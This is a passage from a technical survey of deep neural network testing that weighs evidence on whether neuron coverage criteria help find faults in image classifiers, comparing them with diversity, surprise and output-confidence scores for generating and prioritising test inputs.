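DeepXplore's rule of aiming at uncovered neurons is the most direct way to raise coverage, but on all four networks it found fewer adversarial examples than aiming at random neurons. When Lee and colleagues used top-k coverage instead, the rule again did worse than random on the two small networks, but slightly better on the two large ones.

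The results for TensorFuzz suggest that gradients matter more than coverage. TensorFuzz also used coverage as a guide and tried more mutants per seed than any other tool, but it found no adversarial examples. Mutants could differ only slightly from their seed images, and random changes that small rarely fool a network.

Lee and colleagues found that coverage tracked the variety of wrong labels more closely than the number of adversarial examples. On VGG-19, the tools ranked in the same order by neuron coverage as by variety of wrong labels. This supports Pei and colleagues' view that the benefit of coverage is variety. But the tools also differ in other ways, and even the random version continued only from images that raised coverage, so the experiment does not show what the search would have found without coverage guidance.

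### Adding coverage to an adversarial attack

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) came closer to a controlled test in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two existing attacks, added a term that raises coverage, and varied its weight from zero upwards. One attack, CW, minimises the change to an image. The other, projected gradient descent (PGD), increases the network's error as much as it can without changing any pixel by more than a set limit.

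The extended CW attack minimises

size of the change + α × attack loss + λ × (sum over the chosen layers of the divergence from uniform activation)

where the attack loss is lower when the network's answer is wrong. The divergence measures how unevenly activity is spread over a layer. If one of four neurons accounts for all the activity, the divergence is 1.39. If the shares are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, it is 0.17, and if they are equal, it is zero. Minimising it makes quiet neurons more active, so more of them cross the coverage threshold.

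Harel-Canada and colleagues used eight networks: four for MNIST digits, two for CIFAR-10 photographs and two that steer a car from camera images. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, with λ between 0 and 100,000. They measured neuron coverage at four thresholds, which gave 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, the extra term raised coverage by an average of 17% of its original value.

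They equated defects with successful attacks. The average success rate fell steadily as the weight on coverage (λ) rose, from 65% at λ = 0 to 53% at λ = 1 and 35% at λ = 100,000. Of the 64 correlations between coverage and success, only 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative, but seven of the eight averages across networks were between −0.08 and 0.10. For one CIFAR-10 network, ResNet56, most of the correlations were moderately positive. Overall, the correlations mostly show no consistent relationship, although the paper's abstract states that higher coverage leads to fewer defects.

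The evidence on naturalness is stronger. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured it with two automatic scores. The Inception score rewards clear and varied images, and the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the features of generated images with those of the originals. They left out MNIST because these measures do not suit digits. Of 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness, one was strongly positive and 44 were negative. In one pair of test sets, neuron coverage rose from 0.29 to 0.33 while the FID rose from 0.10 to 2.96, which means the images became much less natural.

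The study also measured how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes. Three of the 64 correlations between this evenness and coverage were strongly positive and 21 were negative. The averages across networks were slightly positive, so these results do not show that coverage generally skews predictions.

In a separate experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 correctly classified images of each digit and raised their coverage by about 40%. Afterwards, 45% of the network's predictions were "8". Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so making other digits look more like an 8 to the network is an easy way to raise coverage.

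### Replies in defence of coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the sole objective and recommend combining it with naturalness and evenly spread predictions. They accept that another method might produce natural images with high coverage. They also examined images from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a coverage-guided tool for driving systems, and again found no strong correlations, with one exception. Many of the driving images had become completely white but still carried their original steering labels.

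A defender of coverage could object to the experiment. Neuron coverage lets different images cover different neurons, but the added term pushes every image towards activating a whole layer evenly. That is a much stranger demand and may account for some of the unnatural images. Almost any second goal would also make an attack less successful, so a control with an unrelated extra term would have shown how much of the fall from 65% to 35% was due to coverage.

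Attack success is also a poor measure of variety. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier comparison by Yan and colleagues and confirmed that coverage-driven generation is less effective than attacks that follow the gradient of the error. But Yang and colleagues also found that retraining on examples from such attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven tests had revealed, even when both methods could make only the same smooth kinds of change. Coverage-driven tests may therefore reveal weaknesses that the attacks miss, although the comparison does not show that the coverage score itself is responsible.

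Yuan, Pang and Wang accepted much of the criticism of neuron coverage but blamed the choice of criterion. They used their own criterion, NLC, to guide mutation and reported that it exposed more varied and better-quality errors than older criteria did. A score can guide a generator well without meeting Kim and colleagues' conditions for a coverage criterion. They rejected NLC under those conditions but still described its performance in experiments as strong, although they questioned some of the experiments' assumptions.

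### Invalid inputs

A generator can raise coverage by producing inputs outside the range of real ones. Boundary coverage directly rewards this, and the surprise criteria in Vekariya and colleagues' fuzzer keep a mutant if it is more surprising than its parent. An image of random noise might score well on both. If the fuzzer still labels the noise a stop sign, it records a failure that isn't evidence of how the network behaves on the road.

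In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) used a generative model to check whether images from three test generators, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, were valid. All three had produced a substantial number of invalid images, which inflated the coverage scores. A generator that produces only valid images can therefore score lower on coverage than one that also produces invalid ones.

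*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2023) compares automatic validators with 220 human judges on images from five test generators. The validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with the people 78% of the time. Because the 22% disagreement is larger than the 16% of images the validators rejected, the true share of invalid images could be quite different. Some valid images had also changed class, so a model's apparent failure on them may be a correct answer.

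Small changes reduce the risk but also limit what a generator can find. Tight limits on pixel changes exclude fog, rain and darkness, and Vekariya and colleagues dropped them for this reason. Testing how a car handles fog requires larger changes, which a person or a reliable validator then needs to check.

### Other internal targets

A generator can also use a network's internals without trying to raise coverage. *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) presented SUNTest, which targets neurons associated with wrong answers. It records how often each neuron is active on training images that the network classifies correctly and incorrectly. By one standard formula, a neuron active on 60% of the failures and 20% of the successes has a suspicion score of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. SUNTest then alters images, keeping changes that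 activate suspicious neurons and make the tests more varied.

Guo, Tao and colleagues compared SUNTest with DLFuzz, Adapt and RobOT, which is guided by a measure of robustness. They gave each tool 200 seeds and at most five rounds of changes. SUNTest triggered 29 to 81 more types of fault than the other tools, on average over eight networks. The researchers also measured NLC and concluded that it was correlated with the variety of faults, because the tools' average rankings on the two measures were similar. The results for individual networks support this conclusion less well.

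| Tool | Fault types, CIFAR-10 ConvNet | NLC, CIFAR-10 ConvNet | Fault types, CIFAR-100 ResNet | NLC, CIFAR-100 ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 71.4 | 21.1 | 377.3 | 34.5 |
| Adapt | 60.9 | 12.9 | 300.8 | 33.0 |
| RobOT | 63.8 | 7.0 | 210.2 | 27.9 |
| SUNTest | 70.8 | 18,666.7 | 412.4 | 32.5 |

On the CIFAR-10 network, SUNTest had nearly 900 times the NLC of DLFuzz but triggered no more types of fault. On the CIFAR-100 network, it triggered the most types of fault, although its NLC was slightly lower than that of DLFuzz or Adapt.

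The comparison also does not isolate the effect of suspicious neurons. SUNTest can rotate, shift and brighten whole images, while the other tools mostly change individual pixels. It also had the worst FID on all four datasets, for instance 68.9 on CIFAR-10 against 2.1 for DLFuzz, so more of its failures may be on unrealistic images. The tools ran for the same number of rounds but took different amounts of time. On one CIFAR-10 network, SUNTest spent 82 minutes finding suspicious neurons and then 11 minutes generating tests, while Adapt took one minute.

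Guo, Tao and colleagues tested versions of SUNTest with parts replaced or removed. Retraining on the full version's tests improved accuracy by an average of 13.1 percentage points. The improvement was 11.5 points when the search targeted random neurons instead of suspicious ones, and 12.7 points when it had no target neurons and only rewarded variety. Since targeting random neurons was worse than targeting none, the version without targets is the fairer comparison, and it suggests that targeting suspicious neurons adds about 0.3 points. Activations still guide the search in that version, because the reward for variety uses them too.

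*One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) compares guided and unguided search on systems that combine a neural network with explicit rules of reasoning. The unguided search chooses at random which mutants to develop further. Both versions used the same seeds, mutations, validity checks and number of queries. Guided search did better in all nine combinations of dataset and model. In one of them, its failure rate was 12.68%, against 1.13% for the unguided search.

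The guidance in that study combined five signals, including closeness to a decision boundary, drift in the network's internal representation and violations of the system's rules, but not neuron coverage. The result is good evidence that guidance can greatly improve a search without adding queries, but a tester might get some of the same benefit from output confidences alone.

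## Whether coverage predicts faults in a fixed test set

A test generator's results depend on how it alters images as well as on what guides it. To remove the effect of alteration, researchers can draw many test sets of equal size from an existing collection of images, score each set, and check whether higher-scoring sets contain more faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of this kind, testing seven coverage criteria along with standard deviation and geometric diversity (GD), the black-box score based on the volume that a set's image features span.

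### Counting faults by clustering

The experiment used six combinations of five network designs and four datasets. Two networks classified MNIST digits, two classified CIFAR-10 photographs, one classified pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and one read house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN). Each network classified 83% to 88% of its test images correctly, which left many failures to study.

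Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered the failures in four steps and counted each cluster as one fault.

1. Run the network on its training and test images and collect every image that it misclassifies.
2. Describe each of these images by 512 VGG-16 features, its true class and the wrong class that the network chose.
3. Compress the 514 numbers into a shorter list with UMAP, a program that tries to keep similar items close together. With hundreds of dimensions, the points lie too far apart for clustering to work well.
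4. Group the images with HDBSCAN, a program that treats dense regions as clusters and leaves isolated points out.

Each cluster of failures counts as one fault, and a test set detects the fault if it contains at least one image from the cluster. The six networks had between 85 and 187 faults each. The method leaves out failures that fit no cluster (between 56 and 213 test images per network), so it misses faults that cause only a few failures.

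To check whether the clusters correspond to real weaknesses, the researchers took the ten largest clusters for each CIFAR-10 network. For each cluster, they added 85% of its images to the training data, retrained the network, and tested it on the other 15%. The original networks had misclassified all of these images. After retraining, the two networks classified an average of 67% and 69% of the held-out images correctly, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters.

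The gap supports the clustering, though part of the gap may have a simpler cause. Images in one cluster tend to have the same true class and the same incorrect prediction. If a cluster consists of cats that the network misclassified as dogs, retraining on it may just make the network predict "cat" more often. Retraining on randomly chosen cats that the network had misclassified as dogs would have shown how much of the improvement came from that shift.

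### Diversity against coverage

For each network, Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes: 100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 images. At each size, they calculated the Spearman rank correlation between each measure and the number of faults, which gave 30 correlations per measure across the six networks.

| Measure | Positive and statistically significant correlations, out of 30 |
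|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

GD clearly did best, but its correlations were weak. On four of the six networks they ranged from 0.25 to 0.39, averaging 0.31. A correlation near 0.3 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the fault ranking. A tester who chose between two random test sets of the same size by picking the one with the higher GD would get the one with more faults roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

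Of the 210 correlations between the coverage criteria and faults, 18 were positive and significant. About five would be expected by chance if coverage and faults were unrelated, so there may be a weak relationship. The largest of these correlations varied with the network and the size of the test set. On one CIFAR-10 network, top-k coverage had correlations of 0.36, 0.28 and 0.27 for sets of 200, 300 and 400 images, but close to zero for sets of 1,000. It had no significant positive correlation on the other CIFAR-10 network. On one MNIST network, boundary coverage had a correlation of −0.30 for sets of 100 images and 0.32 for sets of 200.

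On the other MNIST network, with 1,000 images per set, four of the seven coverage criteria came close to GD, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.32 compared with GD's 0.35. Random sets from one collection also tend to resemble each other, which leaves few differences for any measure to detect. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues made a similar objection to random test suites for Java programs. Coverage might therefore still separate very good test sets from very bad ones, despite the low correlations here.

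GD's results are surprisingly consistent for such small samples. With 60 test sets, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.12 and must reach about 0.25 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.31 everywhere, roughly a third of the 30 results should have missed that threshold by chance, but none did. Repeating the experiment with several hundred test sets per network would give a more reliable estimate.

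Only 13 of 175 correlations between GD and a coverage criterion were positive and statistically significant, so a varied set of images does not reliably produce high coverage.

GD was three to five times as fast to compute as surprise coverage. The slowest measures were k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage, which took about 25 times as long as the others on one network. Their slowness was probably due to the programs used, since Yuan, Pang and Wang later computed boundary coverage almost as quickly as neuron coverage.

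### Why diversity might correlate with faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked whether varied test sets might find more faults only because they reach more clusters of every kind, including clusters of correctly classified images. They clustered all the test images, both correctly classified and misclassified, and counted how many clusters each test set reached, using two networks and four test set sizes. The correlations between this count and the number of faults ranged from −0.27 to 0.17, and only the correlation of −0.27 was significant.

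They concluded that the confounder did not explain GD's success. But the result also raises a problem for their own explanation, because the number of clusters a set reaches is a reasonable measure of variety and it did not help predict faults. GD's correlation may therefore come from something other than variety in general.

One possible explanation for GD's correlation with the fault count is that both use VGG-16 features. If a set contains two misclassified images with similar features, its GD is lower, and the two failures are also more likely to count as one fault. The coverage criteria have no such built-in connection to the fault count. The effect may be small, because most images in each set are correctly classified, but even a small effect could explain some or all of a correlation of 0.3. Counting faults with features from an unrelated network would show how much of the correlation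 remains.

In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the share of misclassified images and either diversity or coverage. This is odd for small test sets. One CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 17% of the test images and has 187 faults, each a cluster of misclassified images. A set of 100 images would contain about 17 failures, which would belong to about 16 different faults if the clusters were equal in size. The real clusters vary in size, so more failures would share a fault, but the number of failures and the number of faults should still be closely related. It is therefore unclear why GD would predict faults but not failures.

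### The effect of test-set size

Earlier evidence looked more favourable to coverage. When Ma and colleagues added adversarial images to the MNIST test images, k-multisection coverage of LeNet-4 rose from 39.7% to 52.3%. They took such increases as a sign that tests with higher coverage are more likely to find defects.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, objected that the enlarged test set also contained twice as many images. As with the Java test suites, larger sets usually have higher coverage and produce more failures. The paper illustrates this with a ResNet-20 and the CIFAR-10 test images.

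| Test set | k-multisection coverage |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary images | 58.53% |
| The same images and 5,000 adversarial ones | 63.83% |
| The same images and 5,000 more ordinary ones | 64.50% |

The ordinary images raised coverage slightly more than the adversarial ones did. The larger test set could also explain the whole increase for LeNet-4. With 10,000 sections per neuron and activations spread evenly at random, doubling the number of tests from 10,000 to 20,000 would raise coverage from 63% to 86%.

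But size probably does not explain all of Ma and colleagues' results. Strong activation coverage slightly more than doubled, from 13.5% to 27.7%. Doubling a random sample should at most double coverage, because some of the new images will cover neurons that were already covered. The adversarial images therefore probably had an effect of their own.

### Adversarial images and ordinary ones

An adversarial image can raise coverage because it is unusual, even if the network still classifies it correctly. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this, in which Yuan, Pang and Wang made adversarial changes to 1,000 test images small enough that the network's answers stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues argued that a good criterion should give this set some credit, but less than the full set of 10,000 ordinary images. Only their own criterion, NLC, did so. They concluded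 that the other criteria respond to the unusual patterns in altered images rather than to failures.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that when coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour finely, adversarial examples turn up throughout the resulting cells, while natural images are very sparse. A correctly classified image in a cell therefore gives a tester little reason to think the rest of the cell is safe. An empty cell is also weak evidence of a fault, since most cells contain no natural image. Because the cells do not separate failing inputs from passing ones, spreading tests across them should bring little benefit.

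Chen, Yan and colleagues tested the relationship between coverage and faults with test-set size held constant. They used nine combinations of network and dataset, including networks for steering and speech recognition. For each combination and attack, they built 500 test sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000), mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. Of the five criteria based on individual neurons, strong activation coverage did best, but none generally had even a moderate positive correlation with the share of adversarial inputs or the share of misclassified ones.

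The likelihood version of surprise coverage did better, with a moderate or stronger positive correlation in more than half of the nine combinations. Guo and colleagues also report in their survey that surprise coverage correlates with error detection and that criteria based on neuron outputs do not. Their finding on surprise coverage seems to contradict Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who found 3 significant positive correlations out of 30 for one version of surprise coverage and none for the other.

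The choice of inputs probably explains much of the difference. In Chen, Yan and colleagues' experiment, the share of adversarial inputs varied from almost none to almost all. Adversarial inputs tend to produce unusual activations, so surprise coverage can change with this share without measuring weaknesses on ordinary images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used only natural images, which makes their experiment more relevant to everyday accuracy, but their test sets had similar failure rates, which makes any real relationship harder to detect. The mixed test sets may be the better guide for a tester mainly worried about attacks.

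In *Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied 11 criteria on natural images, using six datasets and nine networks. The criteria that compare a test's activations with those from the training data (boundary coverage, strong activation coverage and both surprise measures) helped to rank images that cause failures ahead of others. Criteria that follow paths through several neurons correlated strongly with the diversity of the test set, unlike criteria that treat each neuron separately. Aghababaeyan and colleagues had not tested any path criteria, so their finding that coverage and diversity are mostly unrelated may not apply to them.

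Surprise can be useful for ranking single images even if surprise coverage is a poor score for a whole set. Suppose a tester divides the range of surprise into ten buckets and measures coverage as the share of buckets that contain at least one image. Set A has 50 images, all in the top two buckets, and set B has 50 images spread over all ten. Set A's coverage is 2/10 and set B's is 10/10. If the network fails more often on surprising images, set A will contain more failures despite its lower coverage.

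### Comparing networks instead of test sets

Some studies measured the quality of the network itself. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They attacked each one with three methods and retrained it separately on the images from each attack, which gave them 100 networks in total. They measured each network's coverage on the standard test images. Their main measure of robustness was the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an image can change before an adversarial example becomes possible.

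Networks with higher neuron coverage tended to be slightly less robust, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29 by Kendall's tau. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that are in the same order on both measures minus the share that are in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of −0.29 means the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 65% of pairs. Strong activation coverage had a weak positive correlation with robustness on CIFAR-10, and some results differed between families of networks.

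These figures do not show that test sets with high coverage find fewer faults. All networks for the same task received the same test images, so their coverage differed only because some networks' neurons respond more readily. A tester usually has one network and needs to choose between test sets.

Dong and colleagues' second analysis is closer to that choice. They checked whether networks whose adversarial images added the most coverage also gained the most robustness from retraining on them. The only significant correlation they found was a negative one, for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10. But retraining can change a network in ways that have little to do with the added images, so a useful test set might not always produce a more robust network.

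Dong and colleagues also accepted only MNIST networks with an accuracy above 98%. The two MNIST networks in Aghababaeyan and colleagues' study had accuracies of 84.5% and 87.85%, so GD's results on digits may not carry over to well-trained networks, which fail less often and may have different faults.

In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues used eight networks and three datasets to generate images that reached different levels of coverage, then retrained the networks on those images and measured accuracy under attack. Accuracy did not rise steadily with coverage. Yang and colleagues confirmed this in a replication that alternated between generating tests and retraining, which is closer to how developers work.

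Because quality does not rise steadily with coverage, a developer cannot treat each increase in coverage as progress, although the analogy with code coverage would suggest otherwise. A coverage measure can still be useful on average, even if some increases are followed by a drop in quality.

Yan and colleagues also found that most coverage criteria correlate with one another. Dong and colleagues found the same, except that boundary and strong activation coverage formed a separate group. Because of these correlations, poor results for seven criteria are weaker evidence against coverage than seven independent results would be. Good results for several criteria in one experiment are likewise weaker evidence in its favor.

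### What counts as a fault

Studies of coverage also disagree because they count different things. Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted clusters of similar failures, while Chen, Yan and colleagues measured the share of misclassified inputs. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* counted successful attacks as defects. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues point out that developers use "fault" more broadly, to include mistakes in the training code or badly chosen training settings.

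They ran a small experiment to show how much the definition matters. They used DeepCrime, a tool that imitates common developer mistakes, to create 101 flawed networks for CIFAR-10. They also applied adversarial changes to the ordinary test images without changing the original network's answers. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the flawed networks, and the altered images exposed 46.

The alterations caused no new misclassifications, so they added nothing if a fault means a misclassified image. If it means a flaw introduced during training, the altered images detected faults about as well as the ordinary ones. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues suggest that this is because adversarial changes push images closer to a decision boundary. If the original network classifies an image as a cat with a confidence of 0.51, a slight change in the weights may switch the label to dog, while an image with a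 confidence of 0.99 would probably still be classified as a cat. The altered images could therefore help a developer notice when a later version of the network has become worse.

The difference between 44 and 46 is too small to show that the altered images were better. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues presented it only as a counterexample to Yuan, Pang and Wang's assumption that the ordinary test set must reveal more faults. But it may not be a fair counterexample. Yuan and colleagues compared 1,000 altered images with 10,000 ordinary ones, while Kim, Humbatova and colleagues describe applying the changes to the original test set. If they altered all 10,000 images, their two sets were the same size, which removed part of the reason for expecting the ordinary set to do better.

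### Coverage without fault detection

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a bug usually covers much less code than a large suite in which every test passes. A set of adversarial images may likewise find many failures while leaving most normal behaviour untested. They argue that a good test set needs ordinary, borderline, rare and adversarial inputs.

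This is a fair objection to experiments that expect every test set with many failures to have high coverage. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a set of successful adversarial examples should score higher than the ordinary test images, but there is no reason to expect this if coverage measures breadth.

The argument does less to answer Aghababaeyan and colleagues' results. Their experiment compared random sets of equal size to see whether coverage and the number of faults tended to rise together, without requiring every set with many faults to have high coverage. Mostly, the two did not rise together. A tester who can label 400 inputs and wants to find as many faults as possible gains little from a score that is nearly unrelated to the number of faults, even if it measures something else well.

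Coverage could still help show which kinds of behaviour the tests have neglected, but neuron coverage does this poorly too, as Byun and Rayadurgam's experiment with missing digits showed. More detailed criteria may do better, but their supporters would need to show that the gaps they reveal matter to the network's users.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues still connect coverage with faults. They write that the main goal of a coverage criterion is to ensure that a test set can detect all or most faults that might otherwise appear in real use, and they recommend judging criteria by how they respond to test sets that reveal different numbers of real or planted faults. They therefore mostly concede the point about neuron coverage. They explain why high coverage need not mean many faults, but supporters of coverage still have to show that it helps to find them.

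They propose building a series of test sets, each containing the previous one, and measuring how strongly a criterion responds as the sets improve. This would need an extra control, because each set is also larger than the one before, which was the problem with Dola and colleagues' correlations of 0.99. Adding the same number of randomly chosen images at each step of a second series would show how much of the increase comes from size.

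## Choosing inputs to label from output confidence or internal signals

Random test sets of the same size contain similar numbers of faults, but a tester can do better than draw at random. A company with an image classifier may have a million unlabelled photographs and enough money to label a few hundred. Running the network on all of them costs little compared with labelling them, so the company can score and rank every photograph, then pay people to label only those the network has probably got wrong.

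### Scores from output confidence

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed a score that needs only the output confidences:

score = 1 − (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_N²)

where p_i is the confidence in class i. If someone drew two classes at random according to these confidences, the score is the probability that the two would differ. Confidences of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) give 1 − 0.815 = 0.185, and confidences of (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) give 1 − 0.345 = 0.655. With three classes the maximum is 0.667, when all three confidences are equal. The tester labels the inputs with the highest scores first.

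Even simpler scores include 1 minus the highest confidence and the margin between the two highest confidences. Both rank inputs in the same order as DeepGini when there are only two classes, but the rankings can differ when there are more. For example, inputs with confidences of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) tie on the first score, but DeepGini ranks the second as riskier (0.625 against 0.5), while the margin ranks the first as riskier.

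### Confidence against coverage and surprise

Most studies compare rankings by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which counts every misclassified input as a fault. For n inputs, of which k fail,

APFD = 1 − (sum of the failures' positions in the ranking) / (n × k) + 1 / (2n).

If two of ten inputs fail and they rank first and third, the APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. Random order scores 0.5 on average. The best possible score depends on the share of inputs that fail, and is only about 0.85 when 30% do. Feng and colleagues therefore rescaled the measure so that a perfect ranking scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

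A tester can rank inputs by neuron coverage either by putting those that activate the most neurons first or by repeatedly picking the input that adds the most new coverage. The second method soon reaches a point where no remaining input adds coverage. Feng and colleagues found that 22 of the 10,000 MNIST test images were enough to reach the maximum coverage of a LeNet-5 network at an activation threshold of 0.75, so the method could not rank the other 9,978.

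DeepGini scored 0.984 on those images. Neuron coverage scored between 0.38 and 0.64, depending on the threshold, and both kinds of surprise coverage scored 0.658. k-multisection coverage scored 0.599 and took more than nine hours to compute, compared with half a second for DeepGini.

Top-k coverage scored only 0.023, probably because of how the program ordered tied images and not because of anything about coverage. Every image covers the same number of neurons under this criterion, so once the maximum is reached the remaining images are tied. Breaking those ties at random would give a score near 0.5, and reversing the ranking would give 0.977.

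In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) repeated the comparison with new code and 100 separately trained networks for each of four tasks. They also ranked inputs from most to least surprising, instead of by surprise coverage. The table gives some of their average APFD scores, in per cent. The "corrupted" columns cover ordinary test inputs mixed with altered ones, such as blurred images or film reviews with typos.

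| Ranking | MNIST | MNIST, corrupted | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | IMDB reviews | IMDB, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 38.6 | 45.0 | 48.6 | 46.5 | 26.5 | 30.8 |
| Strong activation coverage | 51.3 | 70.4 | 50.3 | 49.9 | 51.3 | 50.0 |
| Surprise, distance version | 92.5 | 69.7 | 61.2 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 65.2 |
| DeepGini | 98.2 | 87.8 | 70.9 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 68.9 |
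| 1 minus the highest confidence | 98.2 | 88.1 | 70.8 | 68.8 | 73.5 | 68.9 |

Ordering inputs by neuron coverage was often no better than ordering them randomly. Surprise did much better, but worse than the confidence scores in every column of the results. On ordinary MNIST images, using surprise directly scored 92.5%, compared with roughly 65% for surprise coverage. DeepGini had no significant advantage over using just the highest confidence.

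The two studies' results differ more on retraining. Feng and colleagues added the top-ranked tenth of a set of adversarial images to the training data. The retrained networks then classified 96% of other adversarial images correctly on average, compared with 83% to 85% for networks retrained on images selected by coverage. They did not report the figure for randomly chosen images. Weiss and Tonella included random selection, used corrupted rather than adversarial inputs, and found that the methods in their main comparison beat random selection by about 1.5 percentage points at most. Coverage sometimes did worse than random selection. The distance version of surprise did about as well as the confidence scores, and on corrupted film reviews it beat random selection by 0.48 points, compared with 0.37 for DeepGini. So internal signals may be as useful as confidence for choosing training data,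 even though they are worse at finding failures.

### Choosing a varied set

The inputs with the lowest confidence may all fail for the same reason. To avoid labeling such repeats, *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) searches for a set of images that is both uncertain and varied. It measures uncertainty by the set's average DeepGini score and variety by the set's geometric diversity, computed from VGG-16 features.

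DeepGD uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with 700 random sets of the size that the tester can afford to label, and improves them over 300 generations:

1. Take two sets, sort each by DeepGini score, and join the top part of one to the top part of the other.
2. In the new set, find the 2% of images with the lowest DeepGini scores. Of these, replace the half that add least to diversity with random images.
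3. Keep the sets that do best on the two goals.

DeepGD ends with many sets of inputs that no other set beats on both uncertainty and diversity. It picks the set closest to an ideal point, which combines the highest uncertainty and the highest diversity found in any of them.

The researchers counted clusters of similar failures as faults, as in their earlier work, and used the same six networks. The table shows the percentage of each network's known faults that 300 selected images revealed. For neuron coverage, it shows the result from the better of two thresholds.

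| Network | Random | Neuron coverage | Surprise, distance version | DeepGini | Highest confidence | DeepGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 22 | 28 | 37 | 53 | 54 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 19 | 17 | 45 | 58 | 56 | 59 |
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 25 | 25 | 40 | 44 | 53 | 54 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 24 | 34 | 52 | 59 | 63 | 64 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 17 | 25 | 45 | 47 | 51 | 53 |
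| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 17 | 13 | 36 | 61 | 58 | 62 |

Confidence therefore found more distinct faults, not just more failures, than coverage or surprise did. On average, ranking by the highest confidence revealed 56% of the faults, compared with 43% for surprise, 24% for neuron coverage and 21% for random selection.

DeepGD's advantage is much smaller, at about two percentage points over the highest-confidence ranking. Part of it may be an artefact, because the diversity score and the fault count again both use VGG-16 features, which the plain confidence scores do not. Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that the runner-up varied between networks and that DeepGini fell ten points behind DeepGD on one of them, so DeepGD is at least a safer choice.

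DeepGD also helped with retraining, which was measured by accuracy, a measure that does not depend on clusters. The researchers retrained each network on 300 selected images and tested it on rotated, blurred and otherwise altered ones. Retraining on DeepGD's images achieved 38% of the improvement that retraining on all the altered images would have achieved, compared with 30% to 32% for three other black-box methods. The researchers left white-box methods out of this test because they had done badly at finding faults.

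### When confidence fails

A tester cannot use confidence scores to find errors that the network makes confidently. An output of (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) gets a DeepGini score of about 0.10 whether the answer is right or wrong, so the input goes near the bottom of the list. Even if the network is well calibrated, so that answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time, about 100 of every 10,000 such answers are wrong, and the tester would label them last.

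Poor calibration can do little harm to a ranking, because a ranking uses only the order of the scores. If a network overstates all its confidences but keeps them in the same order, ranking inputs by their highest confidence gives the same result. The ranking becomes less reliable when the network inflates confidence more for some kinds of input than others, such as images unlike the training data.

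Internal distances might catch these cases, since an image can be far from the training data even when the output is confident. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with a tool called DuFP. It uses activations from the last layer before the output to measure how densely the training images of each class surround the new input, then computes two scores from these densities. Ambiguity is high when the strongest rival class is nearly as likely as the predicted one, and atypicality is high when the input has few close neighbours even in its predicted class. The final score is usually 80% ambiguity and 20% atypicality, after rescaling.

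Li and colleagues used four image datasets and two text datasets. Averaged over all six, the APFD scores in per cent were:

| Ranking | Ordinary inputs | Corrupted inputs | Half ordinary, half adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, most activated first | 48.9 | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| Surprise coverage, Mahalanobis version | 53.9 | 52.7 | 52.0 |
| DeepGini | 85.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| DuFP | 87.7 | 76.9 | 72.4 |

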